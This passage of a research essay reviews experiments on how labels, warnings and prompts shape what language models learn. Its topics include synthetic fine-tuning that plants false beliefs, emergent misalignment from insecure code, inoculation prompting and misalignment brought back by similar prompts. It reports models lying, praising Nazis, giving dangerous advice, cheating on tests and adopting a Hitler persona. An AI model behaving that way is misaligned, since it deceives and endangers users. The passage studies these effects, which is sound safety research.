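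### How one training stage could affect the next

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes the relationship between gradients. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change in the parameters would increase the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, training on a definition changes the loss on a question about the same alias by approximately

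change in question loss ≈ −η (g_definition · g_question)

Here η is the step size, each g is a gradient, and the dot is an inner product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns to predict the definition without getting better at answering the question.

The hypothesis is that the first stage moves the parameters to a region where the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag are better aligned with the gradients of their questions. This alignment helps the model answer the questions when the definitions are right and makes its answers worse when they are wrong. The researchers measured the gradients for new aliases before the model had trained on them and found that alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag.

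They also tried larger batches, in which each training step averages over more examples. Theory suggests this should weaken the tendency towards aligned gradients. The effect of the tags did weaken, and it essentially disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. However, the model also became worse at the task overall, so this is weaker evidence than the gradient measurements.

This mechanism differs from remembering a claim together with its source, as someone may do who reads a rumour in a tabloid and discounts it later. In the main experiment, linear probes on the model's activations as it processed a question could not detect which tag had marked the alias's definition, but they could when the tag came after the alias instead of before it. So when the tag came first, the discounting probably happened during training, and later news that the unreliable source had been right could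 not easily undo it.

### Documents that say they are false

The random tags had no meaning until the first stage supplied one. Plain English warnings already have a meaning, but Mayne and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that such warnings had little effect. They fine-tuned a model on documents that presented invented claims and called them false. Belief in the claims, measured by the model's answers, rose from 2.5 to 88.6 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent when the documents had no warnings. When the documents with warnings were in its prompt instead, the model recognised that the claims were false.

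Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had found something similar with several kinds of label. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. For each claim, they trained their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer refusing to join a new league, to egregious ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

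| What the training text contained | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| A warning that the document is false | Lower only for egregious claims |
| A note calling it a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Lower only for egregious claims |
| A list of the parts that are false | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Real experts and institutions, invented ones or none | No difference |
| An instruction to pretend, at the top of a document | Prevented belief in egregious claims; lower on one test for the rest |
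| An instruction to pretend, in a chat | Prevented belief in all claims |

When the researchers asked the model whether documents with warnings were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. They conclude that the model either did not use this ability during training or used it but absorbed the claims anyway.

The fourth row comes closest to testing whether a model judges authors during training, because the named experts and institutions only suggest how far to trust a document's authors, while the warnings state that the document is false. Changing the experts and institutions made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

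The instruction to pretend was the only label that worked for every claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction led the model to play a role, and that training then changed the role but not what the model says as itself. Inoculation prompting, a technique for limiting what models learn from bad examples, relies on a similar idea.

A simpler explanation may be that the model could take its answers from the prompt, which contained the whole false account as well as the instruction to pretend. *New News* (2025) reports that putting a piece of news in front of training questions about it almost completely stopped models from learning it. The models could already predict the answers from the text in front of them, so there was little error for training to correct. One could test this explanation by giving the model the false account without asking it to pretend. If the model still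 didn't come to believe the account, the instruction to pretend wasn't needed to prevent belief.

### Whether the label predicted anything

The positive and negative results are compatible if a label affects learning only when it has helped to predict other text. In the experiments by Berglund et al. and Krasheninnikov et al., the source or tag indicated which claims would agree with the rest of the training data. In Slocum et al.'s experiments, every document about a claim began with the same warning, and no other training text showed that the claim was false, so a model that ignored the warning would do just as well in training.

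The training objective favours whatever makes text predictable, which need not be the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one the error generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50 per cent share.

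When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59 per cent of the time, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size preferred the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent of the time. These rates were below 50 per cent because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Another false rule was an exception, for unclear reasons. Training may generally filter out an author who makes careless mistakes more easily than a promoter who is always wrong in the same direction.

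If prediction is what matters, a warning should be effective once a model has learned what it implies. Researchers could first train a model on thousands of claims, with other documents contradicting the claims that carry warnings and confirming the rest. They could then train it on new claims, all with warnings and no other evidence about them. The model should learn these much less readily than new claims without warnings. If researchers attached the warnings at random in the first stage, warnings should make no difference in the second, just as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags made no difference when they were right half the time. The claims in the second stage must be new, since otherwise the model might only have learned that particular claims were false.

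Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, did roughly the reverse by teaching a model to trust a label. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of mostly false claims, with each document's claim in a special tag in the prompt. They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on a claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000.

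The original model often went along with a claim in the tag, but its answers nearly always identified the claim's source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in a readout of its middle layers, and this sign of disbelief nearly disappeared after training. Training on a label that reliably predicted the text removed much of the original model's separation between what the prompt claimed and what was true. The new beliefs were still weaker when challenged than those produced by training directly on documents about a single claim. The experiment only trained the model to trust, so it doesn't show that a model could learn distrust as easily.

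### Wording, quantity and scale

Wording may also matter, because a warning at the top of a document doesn't change the sentences that state the claim. Training still makes "The jug is glass" more probable, and the model has to learn that this applies only after a warning. Writing "The jug is not glass" changes the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried something similar, using "is" and "is not" as their tags and omitting the first training stage. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly who an alias was, but not when asked about facts such as where that person had lived.

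If this explanation is right, negation inside the sentence should work without special training, and a tag that predicts reliability should lose some of its effect if it moves from the definition to the top of a long document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results already depend on word order. On the direct questions, for instance, the tags had no effect unless the person's name came last, after the alias.

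Training on many documents might also hide an effect of warnings. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and by 10,000 it was strong for the more plausible claims. Additional documents increased belief more for egregious claims. If a warning cut what the model learned from each document to a quarter, and these effects simply add up, 40,000 documents with warnings would teach as much as 10,000 without them. Belief would remain strong for plausible claims and fall for egregious ones, as it did in the experiment. If so, warnings should visibly reduce belief in plausible claims when the model trains on only a few thousand documents.

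Even so, such a model would be responding to warnings incorrectly. A reader who accepted that the documents were false would not come to believe the claim, however many they read. Reducing the effect of each document would only mean that the model needed more of them before it believed the claim.

Model size does not explain the conflict well. The warnings failed on a model with 70 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the one that learned from the reliable tags. The effect of the tags did grow with model size and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a weak effect in a tiny network trained from scratch on a simpler task. They attribute the role of size in their main experiment partly to knowledge, since a model can detect a false definition only if it has learned, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK.

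Slocum and colleagues compared models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones believed the false claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. They did not vary the warnings in that comparison. As models grow, the difference in how strongly they believe claims from documents with and without warnings should stay about the same if larger models are only better at learning whatever they train on, but widen if they are also better at using what they know about a source.

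## What models infer about the author of their own replies

Fine-tuning documents usually have outside authors, but a chatbot also processes its own writing, since each reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. A model might infer the assistant's goals and honesty from these replies, or from the example replies in its training data. This inference is unusual because there is no independent person for the model to be right or wrong about.

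### Mistaking a choice for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how a model can go wrong by treating its own output as evidence. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from records of the expert's choices can correctly conclude that the box the expert opens holds the prize.

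Suppose the model now has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice of box and o what the box turns out to contain. The deluded posterior and the correct one are

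P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

In the theory of causation, do(a) means that the choice did not depend on its usual causes, here the expert's knowledge of θ. The factor P(a | θ) therefore drops out. Before anyone looks inside box 1, the first formula gives a probability of 1 that it holds the prize, and the second gives one half.

The mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, it should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, rather than any one of the other arms, by 3. But if it counts its own pull as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 6, so they double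 despite the loss. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three example runs with this mistake, and moved towards the best arm in all three runs without it.

For a chatbot, θ might be what the user wants. If a model infers that a user wants a cheap blender and recommends one, it should not treat its own recommendation as further evidence that the inference was right. Ortega and colleagues expect this mistake to matter little when the user's words make the intention clear, but they did not test any language models.

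Inferring the assistant's character from its replies is not a mistake in the same sense. Suppose a model writes a blender review from scratch and happens to begin with "Amazing". It should then give more weight to a promoter's way of writing, so that the rest of the review is more likely to fit the opening. There is no real reviewer whose motives it could get wrong. In a chat, the same inference keeps the assistant consistent, but a few bad replies can also make further bad replies more likely.

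### How quickly examples change the assistant

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers showed the model up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, with answers that fitted a persona, and then asked it a similar question. The five personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. "Yes" fitted the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model could not match the persona just by learning to agree.

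The researchers also steered the model towards or away from each persona. They then fitted one equation to both kinds of influence:

log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The constant b is the prior log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence in the examples, and a is the effect of steering. If α is above 0, each example adds less than the one before. On this account, examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior.

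With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the probability of the persona is 5 per cent after one example, 12 per cent after four, 50 per cent after 16 and 98 per cent after 64. The log odds grow smoothly, but the behaviour seems to change suddenly. With steering that adds 2 to the log odds, the probability would reach 50 per cent after four examples instead of 16.

Llama's answers followed curves of this shape. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The equation also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

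This is good evidence that examples and steering add up on the log odds scale, as evidence and a prior should. It doesn't show that Llama updates by the right amount, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted γ and b to the answers they wanted to explain. An observer who gave every example equal weight would have an α of 0. The equation also fit a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial sentences. It may therefore describe how Llama learns any pattern from examples, whether or not the pattern suggests a kind of speaker.

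### A persona hidden in nonsense

The examples in that experiment openly described the persona. In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) tested whether a model could pick up a persona from answers that reveal nothing to a human reader. One prompt told a model to give harmful advice on a subject such as medicine, and another told it to behave well. After the model answered some questions on that subject, Radmard asked it nonsense questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and recorded how strongly it favoured "Yes" or "No".

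Radmard chose the questions that best distinguished the two personas and put only those questions and their answers into a new conversation. In most cases, answers from the harmful persona made the model favour harmful advice more than random answers to the same questions did. In Mistral Small 24B, the effect also appeared on subjects other than the one used to produce the answers.

Each answer carries at most one bit of information, but many weak clues can add up. If a harmful persona gives a particular answer 60 per cent of the time and a well-behaved one gives it 40 per cent of the time (invented figures), that answer multiplies the odds that the persona is harmful by 1.5, and ten such answers multiply them by about 58.

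The results only partly matched this calculation. When Radmard removed the persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions but left the harmful advice in the conversation, the answers had the opposite effect in Mistral. In Llama 3.1 8B, only answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every subject. Radmard also selected the questions for how well they separated the personas and measured the probabilities of prewritten replies, so the experiment shows that such a signal can exist but provides little evidence of how often it matters in ordinary conversations.

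### Insecure code and the same code on request

Training can change the assistant much more lastingly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. This effect is called emergent misalignment. The same kind of training also shifted truth probes in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment.

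How often models give misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate in the original study was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

The study's most informative control used the same insecure code but had the users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write the code.

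### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues build this idea into a general account of chatbots, the persona selection model. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many kinds of character and that post-training narrows down which of them the assistant is. If a training example has the assistant give reply y to prompt x, the model should update as follows:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

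Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant deliberately puts a security flaw in its code half the time, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 1 per cent of the time (the figures are invented). One flawed reply multiplies the odds of malice by 50 and raises the probability of malice to about 34 per cent. If the user asked for flawed code and both kinds of assistant would supply it 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1 per cent.

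Malice is only one explanation for the unrequested flaws. Marks and colleagues also mention a subversive or sarcastic assistant, and an incompetent one would write insecure code too. As with a blender review, it is hard to tell whether incompetence or dishonesty is the cause, though a merely careless assistant would probably have written secure code in some of the 6,000 training examples.

The account also covers changes unrelated to malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to have lived then, so the training examples are evidence about when the speaker lived.

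Taken literally, the formula fails as a quantitative theory. With the invented likelihoods above, three flawed replies would make malice more than 99 per cent probable, but after 6,000 examples the models in the original study gave misaligned answers to the selected questions only a fifth of the time. This gap could arise because a malicious character might often behave normally, or because the model might treat similar examples as repeats of the same evidence. Without independent estimates of the likelihoods, though, the account can predict the direction of a change but not its size.

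Marks and colleagues don't claim that the assistant's character explains everything a chatbot does. They allow that a model can learn new abilities in post-training, and think it's somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates a distribution over characters. They leave open whether a model could develop goals that belong to no character, and expect such goals to become more likely as post-training grows.

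Some nearly meaningless strings of text make chatbots comply with harmful requests, even though the strings contain no information about the assistant. Marks and colleagues attribute this to faults in the simulation, much as a drunk novelist might write a character badly. That may be right, but if any out-of-character reply can count as bad simulation, few replies could be evidence against their theory.

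### Training with an excuse

If the meaning of a bad reply depends on whether someone asked for it, developers can change what a model learns from that reply by adding a request. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea. To prevent a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, the researchers add an instruction to the training prompts telling it to write code that only passes the tests. They leave the instruction out when they use the model after training.

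In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on Spanish replies written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the models learned to use capitals but still replied in English. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training Claude.

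Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. In their view, cheating on request is evidence that the assistant follows instructions. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the instruction to pretend may have worked the same way.

### Intent or familiar context

Inoculation might also work without any inference about intent. A model could learn to misbehave only when the prompt resembles its training prompts, so it would behave normally once the instruction is removed. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) calls this conditionalization. If that is the whole explanation, an instruction that gives no excuse for misbehaving should work too, as long as it appears in every training prompt.

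The researchers added irrelevant sentences to training prompts, such as a fact about Venus or a description of a perfume designer. In the experiment with insecure code, one of these sentences significantly reduced emergent misalignment. When they replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, its benefit disappeared. This is a problem for the explanation based on intent, because the paraphrases excuse the code as well as the original wording does. In a different experiment, though, paraphrases still largely kept a model from learning a playful style, and irrelevant sentences sometimes made traits spread more. Each data point came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise.

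Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can return when a prompt resembles the training context, even if it has the opposite meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that includes 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In a test that used the same answer format as those 90 examples, the models almost never called themselves Hitler without this prompt, but nearly always did with it. They also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If the models were responding to the prompt's meaning, these two instructions should have had very different effects. The results varied a lot between training runs, and with another inoculation prompt only very similar wordings had this effect.

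Similarity between prompts' hidden states predicts which prompts bring the behaviour back better than similarity in wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training prompt.

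The researchers measured how similar the model's activations just before it answered a range of other prompts were to its average activations on the training examples. The table gives rank correlations between each kind of similarity and how strongly a prompt brought the behaviour back.

| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
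| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The results for capital letters suggest that the same process governs habits with no motive behind them. But the activations might also include an estimate of the assistant's character. If so, two prompts could produce similar activations because the model infers a similar speaker from both. These correlations therefore fit either explanation.

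### Where the two explanations disagree

Models trained on requested code provide a better test. If training only ties bad behaviour to a context, these models should misbehave when a question resembles their training prompts, but if the request removes the evidence of malice, they should behave well even then. Dubiński and colleagues made ordinary questions resemble the training prompts by adding phrases about preparing a class and "legitimate purposes", or by using a template like those used for programming. The table compares their results with those of the original study.

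| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers in a similar context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code nobody requested | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code on request | About 0% | 0.3–0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code on request | About 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | About 0% | About 0% |

The GPT-4o results strongly suggest that the request had an effect. The model was trained on the same code in both cases, but a familiar context brought out misalignment only when nobody had asked for the flaws. GPT-4.1's results are harder to explain. One of its answers in the familiar context was that women belong in the kitchen, which has no obvious connection to supplying code for a class. Perhaps the model treated "legitimate purposes" as a suspicious excuse, or perhaps the request only partly prevented the flawed code from changing the assistant's character.

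Including a reason for bad replies in the training examples also seems to reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the examples included reasoning that could explain the wrong answers as part of a game, the model gave misaligned answers 3.1 per cent of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 6.3 per cent when the researchers removed the reasoning.

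Requesting the insecure code does not prevent misaligned answers in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on unrequested insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on requested insecure code. As expected, the first training step did move the model's preferences towards misaligned answers more when the code was unrequested, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the movement common to both.

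Context can also affect behaviour without ruling out an inference about character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training examples. More distant prompts drew less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead told models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08 on a related set of prompts, though one of the four models, Olmo, reached −0.66.

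Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. This is a good argument against a single character who behaves the same way everywhere, but not against the distribution over characters that Marks and colleagues propose, which also depends on the conversation. Similarly, someone who learns that an adviser lies about medicine would reasonably distrust the adviser's views on diet more than their views on chess.

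### Bad characters from before the training

If fine-tuning selects a character, the model should already have some representation of that character. To look for one, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same replies after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. Removing the resulting directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

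This is strong evidence that emergent misalignment in this model depends on something it had learned before the harmful training. However, removing the directions also kept the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on. It may have lost the ability to play any reckless adviser, which would prevent misalignment whether or not training works by inference.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines what sort of text such representations come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found features in four open models that could cause or suppress misalignment, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The search returned many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but it did when a language model first turned the content into questions and answers.

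The researchers suggest that the structure of the answers or their machine-written phrasing caused the difference. The structure would matter if the models were inferring who was speaking, because a villainous answer to a user's question is evidence about the assistant, while a story about a villain is evidence about a character and perhaps about what its author likes to write. To separate the two explanations, one could have people write the answers and have a language model rewrite the stories without turning them into dialogue.
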